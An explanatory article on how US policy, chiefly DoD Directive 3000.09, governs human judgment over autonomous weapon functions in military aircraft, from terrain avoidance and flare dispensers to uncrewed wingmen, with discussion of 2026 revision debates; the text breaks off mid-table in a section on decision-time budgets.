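# Human control of lethal decisions and autonomous self-defence in military aircraft

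## Autonomy belongs to functions, not to whole aircraft

Autonomy in military aircraft means that software performs a flying or fighting task without a person's input at the time. Autopilots have held aircraft on a heading for more than a century. Newer systems pull a jet up when it is about to hit the ground, release decoys when a missile approaches, jam a hostile radar, or fly an entire route with nobody on board. But air forces generally say that a person must decide to fire a weapon, although US policy does not prohibit weapons that pick their own targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

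One aircraft can therefore be manual in one function, semi-autonomous in another and fully autonomous in a third, all within the same minute. Calling the whole aircraft "autonomous" omits the important detail of which functions are autonomous. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank on defence policy, illustrated this with a toaster and a land mine, which are both very simple automatic devices but differ in the task they perform. It also gave the example of a self-driving car, which stops, goes, changes lanes and might even pick the route, though a person presumably still chooses the destination.

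The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached much the same view as engineers in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force reviewed many government-funded studies that ranked machines by "levels of autonomy" and found them of little help to designers. Such scales wrongly imply that a vehicle can work at one level for a whole mission. The Board wanted designers to assign each thinking task separately to the person or the computer, and to accept that the split may change between phases of a mission and between ranks of command.

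A small drone, like a fighter, can steer autonomously while a human chooses the target. In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia in a raid known as Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, operators still picked the final targets on their screens, while software on each drone could adjust the flight path after the radio link dropped and set off the charge on impact.

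### Selecting, engaging and supervising

The vocabulary for weapons rests on two verbs. To *select* a target is to identify a particular object, or a particular group of objects, as the thing to attack. To *engage* it is to apply force to it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy, builds its categories on who does the selecting:

- A **semi-autonomous weapon system**, once activated, engages only targets that a human operator has selected.
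- An **autonomous weapon system**, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop an engagement.

The American definition of autonomous weapons includes supervised ones, so a weapon that fires on its own is still autonomous even if a sailor is standing by to switch it off.

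"Semi-autonomous" also covers more automation than the word suggests. Under the directive, software in such a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, decide when to fire and guide the weapon to its target. The operator only has to choose what to attack. A "fire and forget" missile, which homes in without help after launch, normally counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected its target beforehand.

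Many writers instead describe human control in terms of a loop. A **human in the loop** must approve each action, while a **human on the loop** watches and can stop actions that the machine starts. The Congressional Research Service pairs the first with semi-autonomous weapons and the second with supervised ones, and uses "out of the loop" for full autonomy. The loop terms have the advantage of applying to any function, not just weapons. For example, a pilot is on the loop for the autopilot.

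These labels depend on how a weapon is operated, so the same hardware can fit more than one. The American arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call to engage or abort, which puts the operator in the loop. The Altius could be an autonomous weapon, but its maker and users have chosen to run it as a semi-autonomous one and could change that choice.

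A **countermeasure** is anything an aircraft does to defeat a weapon aimed at it. A **soft kill** deceives or disrupts the incoming weapon, as a flare or a jammer does, and a **hard kill** destroys it. Jamming is a form of **electronic attack**, the use of radio or other electromagnetic energy to blind or mislead an opponent's sensors and links. A **materiel target** is equipment, such as a missile, drone or radar, as opposed to a person. This distinction is clear for a missile but much less clear for a bomber with five people in it, since an attack on the bomber is also an attack on its crew.

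### From detection to effect

Any system that reacts to something outside the aircraft goes through a sequence of steps. Sandia National Laboratories' *What is Autonomy?* reduces the sequence to sensing, thinking and acting. A finer division has six steps: detect, track, identify, decide, act and assess. Selecting a target covers the identify and decide steps, and engaging it is the act step.

In an automatic flare release, a sensor on the aircraft's skin detects a hot spot that could be a rocket motor. A processor tracks the spot to work out whether it is approaching, since an object on a collision course tends to grow brighter while its bearing hardly changes. The processor then identifies the spot by comparing its brightness and behaviour with stored patterns, which should rule out ground fires and glints of sunlight. The decision follows a rule that somebody wrote long before take-off,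 which sets the number of flares and the interval between them for each kind of threat and the side it comes from. The dispenser acts by firing the flares. The sensors assess the result by checking whether the missile is still closing, and if it is, the sequence can run again.

A long-range missile shot at another aircraft follows the same steps. The fighter's radar detects a contact, and repeated returns build a track of its position, height and speed. Identification draws on a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, on the shape of the radar return and on reports from other aircraft. Somebody decides whether the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may shoot, permit an attack. The missile leaves the aircraft and homes in on the target. The crew then checks whether the target is still flying.

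Software does much of the detecting and tracking, and a good part of the identifying, both when an aircraft releases flares and when it fires a missile. Flares burn for a few seconds and, if they work, make an incoming missile miss, whereas a missile fired at another aircraft destroys it and may well kill whoever is inside.

An error rate that is acceptable in software that triggers a decoy can be far too high for the same software to trigger a weapon, because the mistakes do different amounts of harm. Suppose a missile warning is right only one time in ten. Releasing flares would still be sensible, at least until the dispenser is empty, because nine wasted bursts matter little compared with losing an aircraft and its crew. But an identification of a distant contact that is right nine times in ten would be a terrible basis for a missile shot if the tenth contact might be an airliner.

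### One sortie, six functions

Suppose an F-35 pilot takes off with an uncrewed wingman, a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) of the kind the US Air Force is building to fight alongside crewed jets. Most of the equipment in this hypothetical sortie exists.

The wingman takes off and follows its route under software control. The pilot gives it tasks but does not steer it. This is the least novel part of the flight, since the Defense Science Board already listed automated take-off and landing, navigation between set points and automatic return after a lost link as proven capabilities in 2012.

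An F-35 pilot flying through a valley to hide from radar may look at a display and let the nose sink. To prevent a crash, the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) compares its navigation data with a digital map of the terrain. According to Trimble's *Does Software Now Allow Fighters To Operate Autonomously?*, the system first warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does not respond, the software takes the controls, flies the aircraft to safety and returns control to the pilot. It does this without human approval, which a pilot who has blacked out could not give.

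A radar on the ridge then picks up the fighter. The fighter's self-protection equipment compares the signal with a library of known radars and starts jamming, within limits that the pilot or the mission planners set earlier. Seconds later a missile rises from the same ridge, and the dispenser releases flares before the pilot has spotted the smoke trail. The pilot made the decision about those flares perhaps an hour before, by setting the dispenser to automatic.

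Meanwhile, the wingman's sensors have detected another aircraft. The wingman's mission autonomy is the software that determines what it does in a mission, and is separate from the software that keeps it flying. This software can track the other aircraft, compare it with known types and manoeuvre the wingman into a good position to fire. It then waits for the pilot to decide whether to fire. If the pilot says no, or the link fails before an answer arrives, the wingman should not fire.

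The fighter needs fuel on the way home. On many tankers, an operator steers the refuelling boom into the receiving aircraft by hand. Newer equipment can make the connection automatically while the operator watches.

The story doesn't include a fighter shooting down missiles aimed at it, and no air force has publicly fielded a fighter that does this. Warships and armoured vehicles carry such defences, and some fire without further human approval once the crew has switched them to automatic. The table includes this function because it is the hardest to classify.

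| Function | Who decides today | Whom a mistake could hurt | Time to decide | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain avoidance | Software, if the pilot does not respond to a warning | The aircraft's own crew | A second or two | Safety |
| Flare release | Software in automatic mode, the pilot in manual | Rarely anyone, though a flare can start a fire | A few seconds | Defensive |
| Jamming | Software, within limits that people set beforehand | Few people directly; friendly radios and radars may suffer | Seconds or less | Defensive or offensive |
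| Interception of an incoming missile | On ships and vehicles, software under a crew's supervision | People under the debris, or in a friendly aircraft mistaken for a threat | A few seconds | Defensive |
| Resupply or refuelling | A person orders it; software may fly part or all of it | Crews of nearby aircraft, people on the ground | Minutes | Support |
| Weapon release | A person, by stated policy | Anyone at the target, or near it | Seconds to many minutes | Offensive or defensive |

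### Which decisions stay with people

The US government has accepted in principle that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system", as it wrote in a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes. This leaves open what the level should depend on. The table suggests three possibilities: the danger to life, the speed the task demands, and the label "defensive".

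Danger to life is the obvious test, but it would have to mean something narrower, such as danger to the people on whom the aircraft uses force. The broad test explains why a person releases weapons while software releases flares, but it doesn't fit Auto-GCAS, in the first row. Auto-GCAS takes control of a crewed aircraft close to the ground, where an error could kill the pilot. Air forces accept this risk because the pilot would probably die otherwise.

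Speed explains the automatic flares and jammers, as well as the guns on warships. Some weapons are useless unless they fire faster than a person can react. For these, the person is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", able to stop further shots but not asked to approve the first. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* attributes this use of "on the loop" to the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. But speed does not fully explain which functions are automated. Refuelling takes minutes and software may still do it, while a pilot in a close dogfight may have only a second or two to shoot and still makes the decision.

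Calling a function "defensive" seems to justify making it autonomous only when another condition also holds, perhaps that the target has nobody in it or that there is too little time for a person to decide. A pilot who fires at an enemy fighter that is about to fire is acting in self-defence by any ordinary meaning of the word, but no air force lets software take that shot on those grounds.

Proposals for new rules tend to mix the three. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a set of recommendations from a US advocacy group, would have Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and "time-critical defensive systems" would be fully exempt. The rule applies because an engagement is lethal, but the exemption depends on speed and the "defensive" label, regardless of whether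 the system could kill someone.

Lethal decisions are not always reserved for humans in practice, either. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets inside an area that people had chosen. Those people decided where and when to attack but left the choice of whom to kill to the drones.

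The question is which decisions aboard an aircraft armed forces reserve for people, and which of the three tests they follow when the tests disagree. The tests hardly disagree about flares, because releasing them is a fast, defensive task that seldom hurts anyone. Using an interceptor to destroy an incoming missile is just as fast and defensive, but an interceptor is a weapon, and it can kill people if the software misidentifies an approaching object.

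## How the US directive sorts weapons by who selects the target

An American engineer fitting such an interceptor to a fighter would have to start with Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. According to the Congressional Research Service, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. The Department replaced it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision within 90 days, but news and web searches on 6 December 2026 found no new text, so the 2023 version appears to still be in force.

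Under the directive, a developer first determines whether the system is covered, and then whether a person or the weapon selects the targets. If the weapon selects them, the approval process depends on what it attacks, what it defends and whether anyone supervises it. Some of these weapons go through the ordinary process for buying weapons. The rest need a **senior review**, in which top Pentagon officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban any type of weapon outright.

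### What the directive leaves out

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers to the target, mines, unexploded ordnance, or any system that is not a weapon system. Excluding mines seems strange, because a mine goes off without anybody choosing its victim. The directive does not explain the exclusion, but the reason may be that separate rules already govern mines.

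For aircraft, the most important exclusions are those for unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. The directive does not cover a cargo drone, even if it flies its whole mission without human control, and it covers an armed aircraft only for what the aircraft does with its weapons. Gregory Allen made this point in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for CSIS, a Washington think tank. A Pentagon official had said that he wanted future hypersonic missiles to use AI to improve how they fly. Allen explained that this software would be irrelevant to the directive, however sophisticated it became, because steering a missile is a different task from choosing what it hits.

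### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the directive covers, including those exempt from senior review.

The standard concerns how engineers design the weapon and does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by switching on a ship's defences for an hour, in a stretch of sea where no airliners fly, and then letting the software fire. The standard does not define how much judgment is "appropriate". Just Security reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates.

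The directive supports this standard with more concrete requirements. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and must let a trained operator switch functions on and off. An inspector could check most of these requirements, but would find it much harder to check whether a level of judgment was appropriate.

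The Department also accepts that some failures will happen. The 2023 glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission, and states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, and according to Allen the phrase appeared nowhere in Department policy. Many people, including senior officers, have believed otherwise, and Allen collected examples. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. Two months later General Mike Murray, who ran the Army's modernisation command, said that a lethal effect against another human needed a human in the decision, and that he thought this was well within current policy.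 That was reasonable as a personal limit, but the policy did not require it.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Defense Department official made the same mistake in June 2026, telling the news outlet that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Pelini's office was developing defences against drones, and the directive allows some of these defences to fire on their own without a senior review, so his misreading could have discouraged permissible work. The official's statement could falsely reassure the public that a safeguard exists.

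### How specific a person's choice must be

A weapon is semi-autonomous only if a person has selected an individual target or a "specific target group". The directive's examples of such a group include a particular flight of enemy aircraft and a particular formation of tanks. A type of target is too broad, so a pilot who tells a drone to attack any fighter of a certain model, rather than four particular fighters, has left the selection to the drone.

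According to CSIS, the Israeli Harpy drone can circle for up to nine hours, waiting for signals that match a library of enemy radars, and then dive onto the source. Nobody chooses the particular radar, so the Harpy is an autonomous weapon in this mode. A missile that homes on radar signals in much the same way would be semi-autonomous if the crew had fired it at one radar that they had already located. The Harpy counts as autonomous under the directive even though it uses no machine learning in this role, while a missile with very advanced AI would not if the AI only guided it to a chosen target.

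In some cases it is unclear whether a person or the weapon selected the target. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person did select the formation, but the directive does not settle whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to it. The same problem would arise sooner in the air, since a flight of fighters can split up in seconds.

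A missile that locks on after launch flies most of the way without detecting its target, then switches on its seeker and homes in on what it finds. The directive still counts this missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. So the crew's choice determines what the missile hits only to the extent that their information is good and other aircraft stay out of the seeker's view.

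### Four exemptions from senior review

Autonomous weapons need a senior review by default. Paragraph 1.2.d of the directive lists the weapons that do not:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no mode in which their makers intend them to act as autonomous weapons.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that attack materiel targets to protect bases or platforms with people on them. The incoming attack must be time-critical, or a saturation attack, meaning one that overwhelms the defenders with numbers.
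3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that attack materiel targets to protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets. Non-kinetic force works by something other than impact or blast, such as radio energy.

The exemptions in this list depend on different combinations of danger to life, speed and defensive purpose. The exemption for protecting people involves all three. The target must be equipment, the attack must be too fast or too large for ordinary methods, and the weapon must be defending something. This exemption also requires a supervisor. The exemption for non-lethal force depends only on harm, so a jammer can be used without an emergency or a supervisor.

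The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is oddly broad because it isn't limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. Read literally, the directive allows a supervised weapon to defend an empty drone without senior review in slower situations where defending a crewed ship would require that review. This could be loose drafting, although the directive's flow chart has the same gap.

The scope of the exemption also depends on what counts as materiel. Suppose an uncrewed wingman carries a supervised weapon for its own protection, and a crewed enemy fighter approaches. If the fighter counts as a materiel target, software could kill its pilot to save an aircraft with nobody on board, and the weapon would never have needed a senior review. The directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "materiel" and contains no rule about crews. The exemption itself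 would therefore not clearly prevent the shot, although a commander might well forbid it because the laws of war, the rules of engagement and the judgment standard would still apply.

The directive is clearer about weapons that can switch modes. A drone with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs the review unless its autonomous mode fits one of the other exemptions. Otherwise, developers could easily avoid the review by building a self-targeting weapon and promising to keep a person involved. Regional commanders need fresh approval to switch a weapon later to a use outside the exemptions. A drone like Anduril's Altius, which its users run below its full autonomy, would be harder to classify, because the exemption depends on the weapon's intended modes rather than on what it could do.

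The developer must document why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. If an armed service or agency asks, a working group of Pentagon officials will advise on whether a weapon needs a senior review, but the directive does not require anyone to ask.

### The senior review and its waiver

Three officials must agree before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Three must also agree before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

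Each stage has seven requirements. Before development, the officials check the design and plans, including whether the weapon's way of choosing targets accounts for the risk to everything that is not a target. They also need a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need evidence that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail. The lawyers then complete a full review.

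The first review can come fairly late, because formal development starts after early technology work for the largest programmes and after a preliminary design review for others. Using a weapon in tests, exercises or experiments also does not count as fielding it. A research team could therefore build an early prototype that selects its own targets and try it on a test range before any of the three officials had approved it, though the testing rules would still apply.

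A later version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the original approval no longer covers it. Before the 2023 revision, Allen at CSIS asked whether developers would have to repeat the whole process each time they retrained a machine-learning model on new data. He thought this could make approval, already hard to get, impossible, and suggested that officials approve the retraining process instead. The word "substantially" lets developers make some changes without a new review, but the directive has no measure of how much a retrained model may change before it needs one.

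The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". In the 2012 version, three top officials could request a waiver, apparently together, and the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version lets any one of four officials request it and drops the exception for the legal review, though another paragraph still requires legal reviews for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A waiver removes the need for several senior people to agree but leaves the judgment standard and the testing rules in place. The clause sets no time limit and does not define urgency.

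A provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI legislation, would require the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any such waiver. The notice would have to give the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon, though part of the notice could be secret. Congress could then object, but only after the Pentagon had granted the waiver. The Institute for Law & AI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026.

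### The six functions under the directive

None of the six functions in the F-35 pilot's sortie would need a senior review if the people and software behaved as they did on that flight.

| Function | Treatment under the 2023 directive | What would trigger a senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain avoidance | Outside it, because the software is not a weapon system | Nothing |
| Flare release | Either outside it or exempt as non-lethal force | Nothing, on any likely reading |
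| Jamming | Exempt as non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | Effects that are lethal or physically destructive |
| Interception of an incoming missile | Exempt if an operator supervises | No operator able to stop the engagement |
| Resupply or refuelling | Outside it, as an unarmed platform or a non-weapon system | Nothing |
| Weapon release | Exempt if a person selects the target | Software that selects the target, unless another exemption applies |

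Flares are the hardest to place, because it isn't obvious that a flare is a weapon. The directive again relies on the Pentagon's dictionary, here to define "weapon system". The directive doesn't apply if a flare dispenser is not a weapon system, or if a flare is a munition, since it would be an unguided one. But a dispenser that detects a missile and acts against its seeker could also count as an autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal force, which would exempt it from senior review. None of these classifications leads to senior review, but the choice would still affect a new dispenser run by AI, since only a weapon system has to meet the directive's judgment standard and testing rules.

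The directive's history is clearer on jamming, because the 2012 version gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of exempt non-lethal force. The word "some" was necessary because the 2012 glossary defined electronic attack broadly enough to include missiles that home on radars. Such a missile destroys the radar and may kill its crew, while a jammer only disrupts the radar. The 2023 version omits the example but keeps the exemption.

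An interceptor on a crewed fighter fits the exemption for protecting people almost exactly, because the incoming missile is equipment, the attack is time-critical and there is a pilot on board. But the weapon must also be operator-supervised, which the directive defines as letting the operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A pilot with three seconds to act may have no real ability to do that. If so, the interceptor would not qualify for the exemption, and its developers would need senior approval.

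How the directive treats weapon release by an uncrewed wingman depends on the aircraft's software. A jet that finds a target, moves into position and waits for the pilot's decision is semi-autonomous. If it also has a mode for attacking targets it selects itself, it needs a senior review, unless that mode only defends people or uncrewed vehicles under the conditions described above. The directive therefore allows an American combat drone that chooses whom to shoot down, provided that three officials approve it twice or the deputy secretary waives the requirement.

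### What changed in 2023

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said the directive prohibited no particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense. The structure and central definitions stayed the same, but several small changes matter for aircraft.

The 2012 exemption for supervised defensive weapons excluded "selecting humans as targets", while the 2023 version limits the exemption to materiel targets. Both phrases only determine which weapons need a senior review, and neither is a general ban on weapons that select people. A weapon that picks out individual soldiers needs the review under either version. The change could matter for crewed vehicles. Under the old wording, a lawyer might have argued that choosing to attack a crewed aircraft meant selecting the humans inside it. That argument is weaker now that the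 test is whether the target is equipment.

The Department also widened what a supervised weapon may protect under the exemption from senior review. In 2012 the exemption covered bases with people on them and the onboard defence of crewed platforms. A crewed aircraft could carry its own automatic interceptors, but the exemption did not extend to an interceptor on a separate aircraft nearby. The 2023 version added "networked" defence, so developers no longer need a senior review for an uncrewed wingman that shoots down a missile heading for the F-35. It also covers a wingman defending itself, which the 2012 version did not.

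In 2012 the Department of Defense required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not select and engage targets after losing its radio link unless an authorised person had already selected them. The 2023 version of the directive omits this requirement. The omission may matter less than it seems, since a weapon that began choosing its own targets whenever its link failed would no longer meet the definition of semi-autonomous. But engineers must now infer a requirement that was explicit in 2012, for an emergency that enemy jamming makes likely.

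### How the rule has worked in practice

By 2022, after almost ten years of the policy, no part of the Department had tried to take a weapon through the senior review, according to Allen. He took this as perhaps the strongest proof of how rigorous the process was. The review had 11 requirements across its two stages at the time, compared with 14 since 2023.

That inference is doubtful. Developers may not have sought review because the exemptions already covered the weapons they wanted, because they believed, like Pelini, that the Department forbade anything else, or because they lacked the technology. Nobody has attempted the review, so its record cannot show whether it is demanding or lenient.

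The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and about specific weapons in the review process, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often officials have approved a weapon, rejected one or granted a waiver. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, but noted that the Pentagon had not directly denied it.

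On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a report on the Pentagon's wider oversight of AI. It covered ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors surveyed one official from each project. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the Department's six tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

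The office that helps teach these guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the understaffing and define more clearly what its AI oversight office is responsible for. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October.

Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. The survey also did not test the senior review. Its findings are still relevant to that review, because the 2021 memo was meant to put the Department's AI ethics principles into effect, and Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons with AI to follow those principles. Senior reviewers must also verify that someone will monitor the weapon once it is in use. If three in ten project officials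 cannot say whether that will happen, reviewers may struggle to get a reliable answer.

### The overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the secretary of war, the administration's title for the secretary of defense, to update the directive by 3 September and required a review every year after that. The stated aim was to keep pace with AI while ensuring that the systems the military adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

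The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a senior review that no one had attempted in its first decade could easily look like one. But the memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to correct it when needed. This is closer to having a person on the loop than in it, and the memorandum does not require a person to approve an attack beforehand. The Pentagon could therefore comply by keeping the present standard of human judgment, and probably also by adopting a weaker one.

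Other pressures favour speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to NPR. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to have the command working by October 2027.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the pace. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked six questions about the revision and requested answers within two weeks. Several concerned friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. His most distinctive worry was that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident to make the host country close its bases or airspace to the United States. He had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him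 the following week.

Horowitz, who had since left the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the armed forces would want reliable weapons whatever the policy required, and that the 2023 text could accommodate new technology. His first point is somewhat persuasive, because a weapon that fires at the wrong aircraft endangers its own side. But a commander who is losing aircraft every day may accept more errors than the people living under the battle would. Still, Horowitz wanted Congress to write into law the central role of humans in decisions about force.

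The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would, according to NOTUS, prohibit the military from using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It takes that phrase from the directive without defining it, so the Pentagon would still largely determine what the law required. The bill would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. As of June, it had not reached the Senate floor. Another Senate bill, S.4697, is more specific about responsibility. It defines a "designated commander" as the highest-ranking commissioned officer with command authority over the weapon, which would at least identify a person to answer for it.

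In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for changing the definition of an autonomous weapon. They say people still think of a drone or missile when they apply the definition, although the important choices increasingly happen in software that commands many drones at once. Such software can combine sensor reports, assign targets and determine when to strike, and Bondar and Mande expect it to do so soon without an operator in the loop. They would count any "agent" that can select and engage targets as an autonomous weapon, whether it runs inside a munition or on a command network.

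In the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because their data were out of date, according to NOTUS. A missile in such a case can hit exactly what its operator selected, so rules about whether the missile selects its own target would not prevent the error.

The proposal's scope is uncertain, however. Bondar and Mande's definition covers software that selects and engages targets, but they also write that the directive should reach any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. The broader version would include programs that only recommend targets. It could bring much ordinary intelligence software into a review designed for weapons, leaving officials less time for each system. The narrower version would exclude a command system that sends an F-35 pilot a ranked list of targets and waits for approval. As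 long as the pilot picks one, the missile counts as semi-autonomous, even if the pilot has no time to check how the software drew up the list.

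## Decoys and jammers that act without the pilot

Since flares and ordinary jamming need no senior review, engineers, squadrons and aircrews mostly decide how much of this work to automate. On many aircraft, software can now do every step from detecting a missile to releasing the decoy. BAE Systems' *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System*, a sales page for one of the most common dispensers, recommends the automatic setting as the one that "maximizes protection".

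### What a self-protection suite does

A self-protection suite is the equipment an aircraft uses to detect and defeat weapons aimed at it. It usually has several kinds of sensor, because missiles find aircraft in different ways. A radar has to transmit, so a radar warning receiver can pick up its signal and compare it with a library of known radars. A change in the signal may mean that the radar has stopped searching and locked on to one aircraft.

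Heat-seeking missiles are hard to detect because they transmit nothing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2006), a report on protecting airliners from shoulder-fired missiles. Aircraft therefore depend heavily on sensors that look for the missile itself. The AAR-47, used on American helicopters and transport aircraft, detects radiation from the rocket motor. It estimates the missile's direction and automatically starts releasing flares, according to FAS's *AN/ALE-39 Counter Measure Dispenser System (CMDS)*.

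The suite can release flares, which give a heat-seeking missile something hotter to follow, or chaff, a cloud of thin reflective strips that gives a radar a false target. A jammer transmits radio energy to drown out the radar or deceive it. Trevithick (2026) explains in *Angry Kitten Jamming Pod Testing On HC-130J Focuses On Receiving Threat Updates* that many modern jammers record the radar's signal, alter it and send it back, which can create false tracks on the enemy's screen. Directed infrared countermeasures aim a beam of infrared energy, now usually from a laser, at the missile's seeker to confuse it.

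Flares leave more to the pilot than lasers do. A pilot who expects an attack can release flares before anyone has fired, which uses up some flares but removes the time pressure. A laser is useless until the warning sensor has found a missile. Software then has to run the whole sequence, because no pilot could aim the beam by hand at something approaching at hundreds of metres per second.

But people have made most of the decisions in advance. *TM 1-1520-240-10*, the US Army's operating manual for the Chinook helicopter, distinguishes the program that runs the flare dispenser from a "mission data file" that users write. The processor takes data from the missile detector, works out a response and sends the firing commands. The Air Force's 36th Electronic Warfare Squadron programmed the mission data file used in recent F-15 fighter tests. The specialist who programs the file may therefore have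 more influence than the pilot over what leaves the aircraft.

### Who consents in each mode

The ALE-47 dispenser is in service in more than 30 countries. A brochure from its American contractor, Symetrics Industries' *AN/ALE-47 CMDS*, divides the work into analysing the threat, selecting a response and consenting to release:

- In **manual** mode, the crew does all of it, though the responses they choose from are preprogrammed.
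- In **semi-automatic** mode, the system analyses the threat and selects the type, number and timing of the decoys. The crew consents.
- In **automatic** mode, the system also consents.

Semi-automatic mode puts a human in the loop, but in automatic mode the crew is at best on the loop, because a burst of flares may be over before anyone could stop it. Realistically, the crew can only switch the system off before the next burst.

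Unlike the brochure, the Chinook manual (*TM 1-1520-240-10*) describes both the semi-automatic and the automatic settings as releasing decoys "without operator action" when the missile detector finds a threat. A pilot who selected "SEMI" in that helicopter would be wrong to expect a prompt before release. The name of a mode is therefore poor evidence of who decides, even for the same model of dispenser.

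The crew can change the mode in flight from a cockpit control unit, although a commander or a squadron's procedures may well dictate the setting before take-off. The Chinook's maintenance manual, *TM 55-1520-240-23-10*, also lists a safety switch and a landing-gear bypass switch, which suggests that the dispenser normally stays inactive on the ground, where flares could burn people working nearby. If the dispenser's processor fails, a bypass mode lets the crew release decoys directly.

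### A budget of five seconds

How much the mode matters depends on how long the missile takes to arrive. A missile fired from 3 km away that averages 600 m/s arrives in 3,000 / 600 = 5 seconds. These figures and the ones below are illustrative and don't describe any particular missile or aircraft.

Suppose the sensor and software need 1 second to detect and classify the missile, and a flare needs another 1.5 seconds to ignite and draw it away. That leaves 2.5 seconds for the pilot or the software to decide whether to release the flare.

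| Mode | What remains to be done after the warning | Time needed | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The crew judges the threat, picks a response and presses a button | 3 s | None: 0.5 s too late |
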